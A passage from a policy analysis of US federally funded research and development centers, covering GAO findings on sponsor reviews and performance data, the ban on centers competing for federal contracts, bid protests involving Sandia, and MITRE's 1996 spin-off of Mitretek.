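Other sponsors relied on people closer to the center. Four surveyed the offices that already gave the center work. The Software Engineering Institute's sponsor, for example, asked 91 of these offices what other sources they had looked into. Some had searched the internet, or contacted providers they already knew in the department and other FFRDCs, and concluded there was no feasible alternative. These offices knew the work well, but they had already chosen the center and had little reason to look hard for a replacement.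 Another four sponsors did the analysis themselves.

### Whether reviews have teeth

There seems to be no public count of how often a comprehensive review has ended a center. GAO's 2022 report does not include one because it covered only existing centers, but it does show how sponsors justify renewal. All ten centers in the report had contracts awarded without competition. GAO read ten of the documents justifying these awards, which covered nine of the centers, since the tenth center's was classified. In six documents, the sponsor acknowledged that other sources could meet some but not all of the requirements. In two, the sponsor planned no competition because it considered the center unique.

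More than half of the documents cited the center's independence, its understanding of the sponsor's needs, its speed of response and its technical knowledge. Some also cited its access to sensitive data and its long relationship with the sponsor. The government creates that access and relationship, and a sponsor can then cite them as reasons not to consider anyone else. These advantages are real, but an outside company cannot acquire them, so the review puts little competitive pressure on the operator.

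The sponsor also has its own reasons to renew, because it depends on the center and closing the center would disrupt the sponsor's programs. The FAR still leaves the review to the sponsor, without the outside panel that the Defense Science Board's task force proposed.

The Defense Department must finish its review at least 90 days before it awards a new contract. A sponsor that waited until then would have little time to hold a competition for a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars, let alone move the work elsewhere. The Department of Homeland Security completes its review in the fourth year of a five-year contract to leave time to find another operator or end the contract. This makes it more practical to decide against renewal, but the department's latest renewals at the time of GAO's 2024 audit were still awarded without competition, with $495 million going to RAND in 2022 and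 $862 million to MITRE in 2020.

The annual assessments probably change centers more than the five-year reviews do. Sponsors of seven Defense Department centers told GAO that they used customers' feedback to improve performance. One said that it discussed any rating of three out of five or lower with the center to determine whether something needed correcting. The Air Force collects feedback on the Aerospace center twice a year to deal with problems while a project is still under way. This feedback is useful for correcting individual projects, but it doesn't address whether the government should have the center at all.

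### Missing performance data at the Defense Department

GAO's main criticism in 2022 was that the under secretary's office, which runs the department's FFRDC program, had no guaranteed access to the annual assessments. Primary sponsors had to report each year how much money and staff time their centers used, but not how well the centers performed. Between comprehensive reviews, which could be five years apart, the office relied on sponsors to share performance information voluntarily.

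The office redesigned the form on which sponsors reported spending and staff time because it wanted to see individual projects. That detail could have shown where centers were duplicating work, or where money and staff time would be better used elsewhere. Some sponsors filled in the new form, but others were unwilling and sent less detailed figures in the old format.

Better access would not have solved the whole problem. Sponsors of six of the ten centers told GAO that they struggled to measure effectiveness, because the benefits of a study or prototype may take years to appear or be hard to quantify. They used substitutes, such as customer ratings or how often a center's technology was adopted elsewhere, though a customer can be pleased with a report that changes nothing. The Army was trying to do better with RAND's Arroyo Center by checking after each project whether the work had produced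 a workable course of action and helped senior leaders make a decision.

GAO recommended that the department require sponsors to report performance every year, and the department agreed. In May 2025 GAO still listed the recommendation as open. The department was planning interim guidance and expected to issue a revised instruction in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. Gallo's May 2026 edition still cites the December 2019 version of the instruction, which suggests that the revision was late.

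### Survey gaps at Homeland Security

Two years later, GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2024) examined two centers that advise the Department of Homeland Security, one run by RAND and the other by MITRE, and the program office in the department's Science and Technology Directorate that supervises them. GAO read the latest comprehensive review of each center, five annual assessments, and the documents for 118 of 732 task orders (individual assignments under a contract). The 118 were not a representative sample, but this does not affect the main findings, which concern the department's policies and survey data.

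The program office had 11 performance measures and a survey of the centers' users. The department's guidance requires the comprehensive review to include this survey. But response rates in recent years ranged from 43% to 100%, and the office had not analyzed whether the people who answered were typical. It therefore could not tell whether dissatisfied users were less likely to reply, which would make a center look better than it was, or more likely. GAO also recommended that the office analyze users' written comments more fully and ensure it shared its annual assessments with the centers' leaders, as the rules already required.

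The directorate's check for duplicated research was also incomplete. It looked for overlap between projects proposed at the centers and other research that it funded or supported, but five parts of the department had their own research budgets, and their policies did not require them to tell the directorate how they spent them. Directorate officials estimated that the directorate did not fund about 20% of the department's R&D. A center could therefore begin a project without the directorate knowing that another part of the department was already paying for similar work.

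The department accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still listed them all as open in September 2026. The department's new contract for one of the two centers, awarded in January 2026, requires the contractor to point out, where possible, proposed projects that duplicate others. GAO did not accept this as a solution. The contractor may not know about every project, and the directorate, which is responsible for coordinating the research, still does not have to check for duplication. The requirement also gives the contractor the task of finding reasons not to do work it would be paid for.

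### Too much control at the Energy Department

The three think tanks that complained in 2013 about the Energy Department's chain of command had the opposite worry. *Turning the Page* (Stepp, Pool and colleagues, 2013) was a joint report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the liberal Center for American Progress and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Its main example was the hundreds of staff in the department's field offices, who, it argued, regulated managers and research by proxy and added delay and cost to routine decisions. It called the laboratories' management structures "outdated, inflexible, and weakly connected to the marketplace" (quoted in FYI, *Report Released on Improving Department of Energy National Laboratories*, 2013).

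*Bipartisan report proposes changes to DOE national laboratories* (Physics Today, 2013) describes a plan for the Department of Energy to set the laboratories' direction and hold each one accountable for its results. The plan called for a single under secretary for the 13 laboratories that do not work on weapons, and for laboratories to have more freedom to manage their own research budgets. If a laboratory failed, the department could restrict it or dismiss its operator, but should not respond by imposing new rules on the others.

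The department had reasons to watch closely, and the number of overseers alone does not prove that they slow research down. A sponsor has more reason to supervise daily operations at a center that handles plutonium than at one that writes studies. In 2004 Los Alamos closed for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after classified data was mishandled and a laser accident partly blinded a student. GAO has considered the department's contract management a high risk for waste and mismanagement since the early 1990s. In 2009 it narrowed the warning to major contracts and projects in two parts of the department, including the one that manages the three nuclear weapons laboratories, and the warning was still in place in 2025.

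The think tanks objected to officials approving decisions in advance, whereas GAO's two reports describe how little officials knew about the results. An agency can have both problems at once, and Bell's group had already linked them in 1962.

The Energy Department had been trying to change its approach since 2002. Under its contractor assurance systems, each laboratory collects information on its own performance, and department officials assess that information instead of approving or inspecting individual activities. Many of those involved welcomed the change, but in 2013 the National Academy of Public Administration warned that some laboratories' systems were more developed than others', and that the department had to verify that a system could identify problems before they occurred. When an agency approves less in advance, it depends more on evidence about results, which most of the Defense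 Department's sponsors found hard to produce.

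## Work for other customers and the ban on competing

Between comprehensive reviews, a sponsor can give its center work without competitive bidding. In exchange, the center may not compete with other organizations for federal contracts. MITRE calls this ban "a supremely defining FFRDC value" and concedes that most commercial organizations would find such limits burdensome. It also reports that some centers gave up FFRDC status so they could compete with industry.

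An agency's permission to skip competition and the ban on FFRDCs competing come from different authorities. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 tells agencies to buy through "full and open competition" but allows exceptions. Gallo quotes one that lets an agency skip competition to establish or maintain "an essential engineering, research, or development capability" that an FFRDC provides. The agency may still hold a competition.

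The ban comes from the executive branch, not Congress. If the FAR's proposed expiration clause took effect and the FAR Council let the ban lapse, centers would still be exempt from competition. A center could then receive work without competition and also bid against companies for more, unless its sponsor wrote the ban into their agreement.

### What the ban covers

The older wording, in *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, forbids a center to compete with "any non-FFRDC concern in response to a Federal agency request for proposal". In a request for proposals, an agency describes what it wants and formally asks for offers. Agencies also use other invitations, such as open announcements that ask researchers for ideas, and a literal reader could have argued that the ban did not cover them. Under *FAR Overhaul*, a center may not compete with non-FFRDCs "for Federal contracts", whatever kind of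 invitation the agency uses.

Both versions let a center answer requests for information, or for its qualifications or capabilities, unless the sponsor objects. Agencies use these requests to find out who could do a job before they decide how to buy it. A center can therefore tell an agency what it offers, and the agency may then hire it without a competition.

The ban is narrower than it first sounds:

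- A center may compete with other centers for any federal contract, not only for contracts to run an FFRDC, because the ban protects only organizations that are not FFRDCs.
- The wording covers contracts but not grants. In the FAR's terms, a contract buys something for the government's own use, while a grant supports research for some other public purpose. A center that applied for a grant against universities would not break the ban, though its sponsor could still forbid it.
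- The ban does not reach the operator's other business or its other subsidiaries.

The exemption for parent organizations is the largest gap in the ban. It lets MIT seek federal research contracts on its campus while it runs Lincoln Laboratory. Without the exemption, few universities or companies with other federal work would agree to operate a center. Under the older text, sponsors were "not required" to apply the ban to the parent, and under the new text the ban does not apply to it. A sponsor can still negotiate limits on the parent, as the Defense Department does. MITRE moved its outside work into a separate organization in 1996.

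Congress added another exception for some of the Defense Department's laboratories. DFARS's *235.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* (2026), part of the department's supplement to the FAR, lists three centers that may respond to solicitations for programs that promote the research, development, demonstration or transfer of technology: Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and a communications laboratory that the Institute for Defense Analyses runs. MITRE's and Aerospace's centers are not on the list, so Lincoln can pursue some research programs that they cannot.

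### How another agency hires a center

The rules call a customer outside the sponsoring agreement a non-sponsor. Suppose the Coast Guard is one, and it wants fire experiments at Sandia National Laboratories. It cannot let Sandia bid against companies, but it can go to Sandia directly if the Energy Department, Sandia's sponsor, permits this. The FAR gives the outline of the procedure. The Department of Energy's *Strategic Partnership Projects* (2016), an order that the department has since replaced, shows the paperwork in more detail. Following both, the request would go through these steps:

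1. *Competition rules.* The Coast Guard confirms that it may lawfully place the work without competition. This is its responsibility and not the sponsor's.
2. *The Economy Act.* This 1932 law lets one agency buy goods or services from another. The buying agency must find, among other things, that a commercial enterprise could not supply them as conveniently or cheaply. The Coast Guard puts its finding in writing and sends it to the Energy Department.
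3. *The private sector.* The Coast Guard also sends documents on whether the work would compete with domestic industry. Under the FAR, a center may work for another agency only when the work is "not otherwise available from the private sector".
4. *The sponsor's decision.* An Energy Department contracting officer certifies that the work fits Sandia's mission, will not harm the department's own programs there, will not put Sandia in direct competition with domestic companies and will not burden the department's resources later. The 2016 order did not allow the officer to leave these judgments to Sandia's operator.
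5. *Price and contract.* The Energy Department charges the full cost, including a share for research that the laboratory chooses for itself. The contracting officer then adds the work and the money to the laboratory's existing contract.

The FAR's test is stricter than the Economy Act's, at least on paper. If a company could run the experiments at twice the price, the Coast Guard could make its Economy Act finding, but the work would fail the FAR's test because it would still be available from the private sector.

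The safeguard against competing with industry depends on how well the Coast Guard searches for alternatives. The 2016 order included a sample statement in which the requesting agency declares that "to the best of our knowledge" the work would not place the laboratory in direct competition with industry. An agency that signs it already wants to use the laboratory. The sponsor also has some reason to accept the statement, because outside work helps maintain the laboratory's skills, which the Energy Department lists among the purposes of such projects.

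### Work for private customers

The ban covers only federal contracts, so it does not stop a center from working for a company. Some sponsors go further and bar their centers from competing for private-sector contracts, and the Defense Department bars its centers from all commercial work. *Department of Homeland Security* (Davey, 2003), an earlier Congressional Research Service report, overstates the FAR rule by applying it to private-sector contracts too.

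A center must not use its privileged access to information or facilities to compete with the private sector. The older text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) was weaker, describing such competition only as "not the Government's intent". The sponsor also decides whether its center may work for outside customers, and which kinds.

The Energy Department allows its laboratories to work for companies under conditions it revised on August 5, 2026. The department's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026) lets laboratories offer outsiders their specialized facilities and expertise where private facilities are inadequate. The work must benefit the laboratory's mission without harming the department's programs or putting the laboratory in direct competition with domestic companies.

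The new order also lets the operator make some of the decisions about which projects are acceptable. A contracting officer can approve a "master scope of work", which describes acceptable projects in advance. The operator then decides whether a project fits and sends the department its reasons in writing, without needing individual approval from the officer. This should speed up routine work, but the operator has an interest in deciding that a paying project fits. Department officials can review its decisions, and if they find that an operator has misused delegated authority to sign agreements, they must withdraw that authority at once. Companies can also complain to an ombudsman, whom each laboratory's operator must appoint under a 2000 law to hear outsiders' objections to its partnerships.

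According to NCSES, businesses paid for $256.7 million of the $31.8 billion that centers spent on R&D in fiscal year 2025, or about 0.8%. Business funding made up roughly half of all nonfederal funding.

Other federal agencies are much bigger customers. Neither NCSES nor Gallo gives a total for what they spend, but their figures for fiscal year 2024 allow a rough estimate. The Energy Department's 16 laboratories spent about $21.3 billion of federal money on R&D that year, but the department provided only $17.9 billion to all centers combined. At least $3.4 billion, or 16% of the laboratories' federal money, therefore came from other agencies or from sources that the laboratories did not identify. The Defense Department paid for $6.6 billion of R&D at all centers, but its own ten centers spent only $4.8 billion of federal money, so at least $1.8 billion must have gone to centers that other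 agencies sponsor.

Companies therefore could lose much more federal work than commercial work to the centers, and both disputes described next arose over federal contracts.

### Two protests over Sandia

A company that thinks an agency broke the rules in awarding a contract can protest to GAO, which decides these disputes and also audits agencies. GAO has ruled on what happens when a company includes a center as a partner in its bid.

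In January 1991 the Air Force asked for proposals to design and build a device that radiates high-energy microwaves, at a cost of about $6 million. Three companies responded. Kaman Sciences bid $4.7 million with Sandia as its partner, and Sandia's share was $1.9 million, or 40%. The evaluators liked the team's design because it used a single switch and would be easier to maintain in field tests. Energy Compression Research Corporation bid $6.7 million for a design with 216 switches, which the evaluators considered too risky. Kaman won, and Energy Compression protested.

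The Air Force argued that the ban applied only when a center was the main contractor, and that the Energy Department had approved Sandia's participation. GAO rejected both arguments in *B-243650.2, Nov 18, 1991* (1991). The regulation did not distinguish main contractors from subcontractors, so GAO considered how much the center's participation affected the procurement, technically and in cost. Sandia's expertise had distinguished Kaman's proposal from its rivals', and Sandia's work had helped Kaman offer the lowest price. GAO did not treat the Energy Department's approval as decisive, because Kaman had asked for it only after submitting its proposal and had not mentioned the Air Force competition.

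Energy Compression won its protest but did not get the contract. It had filed too late to stop the work automatically, and by November the project was about half finished. GAO thought it impractical to recommend ending Kaman's contract, so Energy Compression could recover only the costs of its proposal and protest. The Air Force's mistake was having Sandia compete with private companies. GAO said the Air Force could have negotiated with Kaman and Sandia alone if it had met the legal requirements for doing so.

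In the other case, the agency corrected itself. The Coast Guard chose Logicon RDA for up to five years of fire research, and Logicon's proposal included Sandia as a subcontractor. After a losing bidder, Hughes Associates, complained, the Coast Guard agreed that the arrangement broke the ban, ended Logicon's contract and gave the work to Hughes. Logicon then protested to GAO, which sided with the Coast Guard in *Matter of: Logicon RDA* (1997).

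Logicon pointed out that Sandia's staff would work only 11.8% of the hours, but GAO thought other measures were more realistic. Sandia accounted for about 29% of the cost and 6 of the 11 key staff, and without those six people the proposal would not have met the minimum requirements. The Coast Guard had also found nothing in the planned work that only Sandia could do. As in 1991, the Energy Department had approved Sandia's participation, and GAO again held that this was not decisive, because the agency that buys the work must judge whether it puts a center in competition with industry.

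GAO set no percentage above which a center's role counts as competing. A bidder that wanted a center for a minor test might be allowed to use it, but could not be sure in advance. The Energy Department removed much of this uncertainty for its own laboratories with a 2016 order that barred them from joining a head-to-head competition as a bidder, team member or subcontractor, however small the role. They could still answer general research announcements that did not lead to such a competition, if reviewers chose proposals on merit and the agency was not seeking a specific system or piece of hardware, which would have excluded the Air Force's microwave device.

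In both cases, the sponsor that was supposed to enforce the ban had approved the arrangement, and a rival company caught the problem. Rivals are well placed to do this when an agency holds a competition, because they know they have lost. They have much less information when an agency sends work directly to a center.

### The dispute with private contractors

The exemption from competition has had critics for decades. One objection, which Gallo traces to a 1988 GAO report, is that the government does not get the best research at the best price without competition. In 1997 a Defense Science Board task force concluded that the lack of competition was "not justified" for much of the work at FFRDCs and was against the Defense Department's long-term interest. That conclusion is compatible with the 1995 task force's support for keeping the designation, because a department can keep a center and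 still put some of its work out to bid.

The Professional Services Council, the contractors' trade association, also argued in its 2012 report that companies' technical abilities had grown so much since the Second World War that continuing to rely on centers contradicted the reason for having them. According to Davey, the council complained that centers had received contracts that private firms had originally competed for.

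Government officials conceded part of this. Davey reports that the Defense and Energy Departments asked their centers to define their core work, and each department then identified some work that could go out to bid. This helps only if sponsors apply the definitions strictly. A sponsor in a hurry may still find it easier to give a task to the center than to spend months on a competition.

Supporters of the centers also argue that the ban makes them useful. In 2002, Congress called for a homeland security center whose planned tasks included coordinating the new department's research, some of which contractors would carry out. Supporters thought an FFRDC was ideal for this coordinating role because it could not compete for federal contracts or develop commercial products.

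In 2016, the Defense Business Board largely accepted the industry's claim about companies' abilities, but it still saw reasons to use centers. It cited their freedom from conflicts of interest, their access to confidential information, and historical knowledge and experience that companies did not have.

These reasons are not equally strong. A center's historical knowledge comes partly from having received the work for decades, so a center would have less of it if agencies had spread the work around. The need to handle confidential information is a stronger reason. A company may have no conflicts of interest on one program but acquire them on the next, when it wants to bid or when a weapons manufacturer buys it. Competing companies have less reason to fear showing their designs to a center, because it cannot bid against them on any program. The board's finding does not show how much of the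 centers' work involves such information. Counting those projects would do more to settle the argument than further claims about who has the better engineers.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016, Congress required the Defense Department to review whether organizations that gave technical advice on its programs gained an unfair advantage in competing for work. In their explanatory statement, lawmakers counted the centers among these advisers, along with contractors, UARCs, nonprofits and federal laboratories. They also told the department to compare awarding work directly to its advisers with open competition.

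The dispute involves less money than the sector's total suggests. The council's case is strongest for systems engineering, and the five centers that specialize in it account for about a tenth of all the centers' R&D spending. However, the laboratories' work may be moving closer to what companies do. According to Gallo, basic research fell from 38% of the centers' federally funded R&D in fiscal year 2007 to 21% in 2024, while applied research rose from 25% to 40%. Centers classify their own work, so some of the change may come from how they report it.

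### Mission creep

A center can also take work from companies gradually, by moving into new fields or finding new customers. Critics call this mission creep. Davey writes that it was a particular worry after the Cold War, when the Defense Department's research budgets shrank and observers suspected centers of diversifying beyond their original purposes. A vague mission makes this easier, because almost any task can seem to fit it.

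Gallo reports that "some analysts" think diversification defeats the purpose of a center and serves the sponsor's mission ineffectively. Her source is a letter from the president of the Professional Services Council, whose members would benefit if centers had a narrower role. A 1995 task force that advised the energy secretary accepted that the national laboratories could apply their skills to new problems, but said this "should not be a license to expand" into areas that other researchers already covered well.

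If a center can serve several agencies, an agency that needs a rare facility for a few months does not have to build its own, and the outside work can keep specialists busy when the sponsor has less for them to do. But the center may become too occupied with other customers to respond quickly to its sponsor, and quick response is one of the main reasons to have a center.

Gallo describes one safeguard against this at the Energy Department. If outside work at a laboratory under the department's Office of Science reaches "20% above the FFRDC's operating budget", the department must conduct an in-depth review before approving it. She presumably means work that exceeds 20% of the budget, since the literal wording would let a laboratory do more work for others than for its sponsor without this review. Her source is the 1995 task force's report, so the threshold may be out of date. It would not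 have applied to Sandia, which belongs to the department's nuclear weapons complex.

Under the Energy Department's orders of 2016 and 2026, officials approve an annual level of outside work for each laboratory, and the laboratory needs permission to exceed it. A fixed percentage would be harder to relax under pressure, but an annual level lets officials consider how busy a laboratory is with the department's own work.

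The Defense Department relies more on the limits in each center's core statement and on the yearly ceiling that Congress sets on staff time. The Defense Business Board pointed out that the ceiling does not apply to work for other agencies, so it cannot stop a center from growing by taking on more of that work. The board recommended that independent experts examine each center's mission, the quality of its work and the relevance of its expertise every seven to ten years. These experts would have less reason than the sponsor to approve of how the center had grown.

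## MITRE's 1996 split and the separation of outside work

Limits on a center's outside work achieve little if its operator can take on the same work through another division. By the mid-1990s MITRE had two such divisions. The Defense Department objected to MITRE's plans for them, and in early 1996 MITRE moved their work into a new company, Mitretek Systems, and cut ties with that company.

### How MITRE's other business grew

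MITRE started in 1958 with about 480 people from Lincoln Laboratory to develop an automated air defense system for the Air Force. In the 1960s it began working on civilian air-traffic control, and it later found other civil agencies that needed similar computer and communications systems. Halasz's company history, *MITRE Corporation*, lists work on the FBI's crime information system, medical records for the National Institutes of Health and a computer system for the Securities and Exchange Commission. MITRE also worked on storing radiological images on computer tape for Georgetown Hospital. By 1988 it had 5,800 employees and revenue of $463 million.

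In the mid-1990s, about 70% of MITRE's work was still on command, communications and intelligence systems for the armed forces, and MITRE also ran a center for the Federal Aviation Administration. The two outside divisions accounted for about 11% of its total effort, according to GAO's August 1996 report on the Defense Department's centers, *Federally Funded R&D Centers*.

The department had itself encouraged this kind of growth in the early 1970s, when it urged its centers to diversify. In 1976 its reviewers found that centers that had not diversified became less efficient and had poor morale as defense research budgets shrank. The reviewers still wanted the systems engineering centers to limit themselves to defense work. They recommended that MITRE create a separate organization for its other work, which it did 20 years later.

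Budgets shrank again after the Cold War. The department's funding for its centers fell almost 26% after inflation between fiscal years 1990 and 1995, and in October 1994 MITRE laid off 300 of its 5,500 employees. Outside customers were therefore most valuable to MITRE when Congress was also scrutinizing the centers.

### Who objected

Commercial engineering firms argued they could do MITRE's work for less. They resented its exemption from competitive bidding and taxes. They also resented its power over them, since MITRE helped agencies review the firms' proposals and then monitored the firms' work. An audit that criticized how MITRE spent its fees made matters worse.

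In 1994 a Senate committee complained that operators' outside organizations had produced "an ambiguous legal, regulatory, organizational, and financial situation" and told the Defense Department to report on them. The department was also concerned that sponsors could not follow the work these organizations did. When a center worked for another customer, the work ran through the center's contract, so the sponsor could follow it. Moving that work to another division of the operator kept it apart from the sponsor's projects but also took it out of the contract.

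### The department's rules for operators

The Defense Department sent Congress a plan for managing its centers in May 1995. Paul Kaminski (1996), the under secretary in charge of acquisition, described the resulting rules in *DoD-Sponsored R&D Centers*, his March 5, 1996, testimony to a House subcommittee. One rule limited each center to "core" work, meaning tasks that fit its mission and needed its special relationship with the sponsor. Sponsors reviewed their current projects and identified about $43 million of work that did not qualify and was to leave the centers.

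Another rule covered what operators did outside their centers. Their other work was now subject to "sponsor review and/or approval" and had to meet four conditions:

- It must not detract from the center's work.
- It must be in the national interest.
- It must not undermine the independence, objectivity or credibility of the center's work.
- The operator must not win it by exploiting access or information that it has through the center.

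The fourth condition deals most directly with the companies' complaint, but it is hard to enforce because a sponsor would need to know how the operator had won each job. The second condition is easy to satisfy when the customer is a federal agency. Kaminski's "and/or" also left it unclear whether a sponsor could veto a project or only review it. GAO thought the criteria would work only as well as the sponsors' reviews of proposed projects. It had found that the new definitions of core work differed little from the old descriptions of what centers did.

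The department also set up the independent panel that the Defense Science Board's task force had recommended. Its six members came from industry and government. Their duties included reviewing how much work the centers did for other customers and whether that work was appropriate. GAO staff who attended the first meetings reported that members asked both officials and the centers tough questions.

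None of this prohibited operators from having other business. Of the eight organizations that ran Defense Department centers, all but the Institute for Defense Analyses had some. RAND's five outside divisions accounted for about 32% of its effort, almost three times MITRE's share, but only MITRE split. This is probably because RAND did policy research, while MITRE did systems engineering and helped judge the companies that built military systems, so its other interests worried people more. David Bell's group had already distinguished between these two kinds of work in 1962.

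### The decision to split

MITRE first proposed that an affiliated organization handle its commercial and other outside work. The department rejected the proposal, and MITRE's board of trustees then decided to split the corporation.

Accounts differ on how much choice MITRE had in that decision. In written testimony for the March 5 hearing, also titled *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996), GAO said the department had "required" MITRE to spin off a separate corporation. Kaminski told the same hearing that the department "did not specifically mandate the split". GAO's August report, on which the department had commented, attributes the decision to the board. In a speech to MITRE's employees that October, *DoD-Sponsored FFRDCs* (1996), Kaminski called the split "MITRE's decision". The accounts are consistent if the department ruled out the affiliate and left MITRE to choose between giving up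 the work and giving up control of it.

The separation was much stricter than an internal barrier between divisions:

- *Control.* Mitretek had its own board of trustees and its own officers. The two companies could have no trustees, officers or staff in common.
- *Dealings.* Neither company could subcontract work to the other. Without this rule, engineers could have moved between the two companies' projects and taken knowledge from defense work with them.
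- *Assets.* The department insisted that the division of costs, assets and liabilities be lawful and justified, and that the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks defense contractors' books, be able to audit it.

The audit condition matters because a nonprofit that depends on government contracts acquires much of what it owns with government money. Without the audit, MITRE could have transferred some of those assets to a company outside the sponsor's control, or left the center with more than its share of the debts.

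### What MITRE gave up

Mitretek began with 750 employees, mostly in the Washington area, and a $70 million backlog of contracts, according to Nextgov's *Mitre spinoff targets broader client base* (1996). It took over MITRE's part in developing the FBI's automated fingerprint system, along with information technology projects for the General Services Administration, the Postal Service and the Department of Veterans Affairs.

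The 750 people were about one in seven of MITRE's 1994 employees. The lost income is harder to measure, because a backlog is the work remaining under existing contracts and may cover more or less than a year. As a rough check, 11% of the effort of a company with about $500 million in revenue would bring in about $55 million a year. MITRE's revenue was $488.1 million in 1997, slightly more than in 1988 before inflation. Its workforce had fallen to 3,500, but Mitretek and the 1994 layoffs explain only about half of the 2,000-person drop.

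MITRE also gave up possible future customers. Its new president, Victor DeMarines, said it would work for the military and the Federal Aviation Administration but no longer for other civil agencies or private companies.

In return, MITRE kept both of its centers and the department's public support. Kaminski said the split would focus MITRE on its centers and "neutralize any concern" about unfair advantage over commercial firms. The split may not have saved the relationship, because Kaminski was already defending the centers strongly before Congress and nobody in these accounts threatened to take the defense center away from MITRE. The safer conclusion is that the split removed an argument critics were using against both MITRE and its sponsor.

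The companies' grievance remained after the split, because Mitretek intended to work much as MITRE had. It would be a nonprofit, would not compete against commercial companies and would negotiate contracts directly with agencies. Some vendors told Nextgov that MITRE had received such contracts for work that an ordinary company could easily have done. Ken Johnson, an executive at the contractor Cordant, accepted that the Defense Department and the aviation agency needed an unbiased adviser but argued that most civil agencies did not. By this reasoning, the split kept MITRE for the customers with the best case for a captive adviser, while Mitretek could seek contracts without competition from agencies whose case was weaker.

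Losing FFRDC status did not automatically end such awards. The Defense Department used the same exception in the 1984 competition law for its university-affiliated centers, which are not FFRDCs. But Mitretek had no sponsor committed to giving it steady work. According to Nextgov, its president, Barry Horowitz, thought it had to diversify further to maintain the quality of its government work. He planned to create a subsidiary for private-sector clients by the end of the year, under strict policies meant to prevent conflicts of interest for Mitretek.

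### From Mitretek to Noblis

Mitretek now operates as Noblis. Horowitz had not expected it to grow much beyond its original size, but Noblis's *Our History* describes growth through acquisitions to nearly four times that size, which would mean almost 3,000 people if it refers to staff. It has also expanded into defense and intelligence, the field that MITRE kept in 1996. The terms of the split, as GAO and Kaminski described them, limited dealings between the two companies but did not reserve military customers for MITRE or otherwise restrict the markets each company could enter.

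Noblis still describes its work as "in the public interest" and stresses its independence and objectivity. These claims may be sincere, but Noblis, unlike an FFRDC, has no sponsor to test them in regular reviews or refuse its outside work. A contracting officer can check Noblis for conflicts of interest on a particular contract, as with any contractor, but no agency is responsible for the company's overall character.

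Mitretek's promise not to compete with commercial companies was voluntary too. Noblis omits it from its history and says instead that the company was created to be "more agile and responsive to the changing landscape of government contracting". The company still uses public-interest language after 30 years, but it is not bound by the restrictions that made such language checkable at MITRE.

### MITRE's return to civil agencies

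DeMarines's promise to stay away from other civil agencies lasted about two years. MITRE's *Our Story* records that in 1998 it formed a center to support the Internal Revenue Service and other Treasury agencies. Ten years later the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose projects had gone to Mitretek, became a co-sponsor of that center. MITRE (2025) also lists the Social Security Administration and the Commerce Department as co-sponsors. Five of MITRE's six centers now serve civil agencies.

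MITRE had therefore regained the kind of customer it gave up. Before the split, much of its civil work sat in divisions that no sponsor supervised, whereas the new work came with sponsoring agreements, comprehensive reviews and the ban on competing. This seems better for the government than either the old divisions or an unsupervised spin-off, provided that each agency needs a center.

MITRE advises many agencies without the kind of separation it had from Mitretek. One MITRE vice president, Yosry Barsoum, directs both the Homeland Security center and the cybersecurity center for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The 1996 terms would not have allowed two companies to share an officer like this, although here both customers are federal agencies and neither buys from the other.

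### Lighter forms of separation

Since the split, MITRE has also returned to working with private companies. In 2019 it created MITRE Engenuity, which it describes as a foundation to "solve complex public challenges with private sector resources". A program funded by companies has to be run outside MITRE's defense center, which may not do commercial work. MITRE can run such a program because, as the center's operator, it is exempt from the competition ban.

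Engenuity's first program was the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which had 13 founding members, according to SecurityWeek. Despite its name, the center is not an FFRDC. Companies and other organizations pay for its joint research on cyber defense, which uses ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalog of attackers' methods. Engenuity also tested commercial security products and services. In June 2024, for example, it published results for 11 firms that manage security for other organizations.

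This raises the same kind of question as in 1996. MITRE runs two government centers concerned with security, and a company that supports its private research might also sell to an agency that one of those centers advises. The risk is reduced because the private center publishes its research free of charge, which gives a member less of an advantage than a client with exclusive results, and because its product tests do not rank vendors. But these are MITRE's own safeguards, whereas in 1996 the department demanded a separation that MITRE could not reverse by itself.

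The boundary between MITRE and Engenuity has moved. In April 2024 MITRE Engenuity was operating the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. By 2026 the center described itself as "operated by MITRE", still with private funding, and MITRE had issued the December 2025 round of product tests in its own name. The separate name also did little to protect MITRE's reputation. Techzine blamed MITRE when it criticized the design of the 2024 tests.

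The Aerospace Corporation, MITRE's closest counterpart, met more resistance in 1995 when it proposed a light separation, with an affiliate for work outside its center. The Air Force, its sponsor, was very reluctant because it doubted that the arrangement could avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. In 1996 SAIC, a for-profit contractor, proposed to merge with Aerospace and run it as an ordinary company without FFRDC status. Kaminski told MITRE's staff that the department had not decided, but that it might respond by putting Aerospace's tasks out to bid in "bite-sized pieces", which could discourage the merger. Much of what SAIC hoped to acquire was work that Aerospace received without competition, and the department could open that work to bidders. Aerospace is still a nonprofit that runs an FFRDC for the Air Force.

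## Conflict-of-interest rules for centers and the organizations that run them

MITRE and the Aerospace Corporation ran into trouble in the 1990s because they wanted to advise the government while pursuing other business. Under procurement rules, this is an organizational conflict of interest.

### Three kinds of conflict

Procurement lawyers usually divide these conflicts into three kinds, following a 1995 GAO decision about a military health care contract.

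*Biased ground rules* arise when an organization helps write the terms of a purchase and could profit from how they are written. Suppose the Aerospace Corporation's engineers drafted the requirements for an Air Force satellite while another division of the company sold antennas. The engineers could choose a requirement that suited their colleagues' antenna and few others. Rival companies would have trouble proving this, because the harm would be done before anyone bid.

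*Impaired objectivity* arises when an organization has to judge something in which it has a stake. If MITRE tested a command system for the Air Force and an affiliate had written the software, an honest negative report would cost the affiliate money. The stake need not be commercial. Engineers evaluating a design that their own organization recommended five years earlier also have a reason to judge it favorably.

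*Unequal access to information* arises when government work gives an organization nonpublic information that would help it win a contract. GAO's *Federal Research*, a 2019 study of the Defense Department's five study and analysis centers, reports that the Army cited this risk in 2016 when it chose RAND's Arroyo Center to study how long-term budget trends would affect the Army's capabilities. The researchers needed the department's planning scenarios, which describe the conflicts the military prepares for. The Army concluded that access to these scenarios would have given an industry contractor an advantage over its competitors.

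The competition ban does a lot to prevent biased ground rules and unequal access to information, since a center cannot bid against companies for work it helps to define. It does much less to protect objectivity, because an adviser can have a stake in a decision without bidding for anything. The disputes over Dennis Blair in 2006 and RAND in 2023 were both about objectivity.

### Stricter rules for centers

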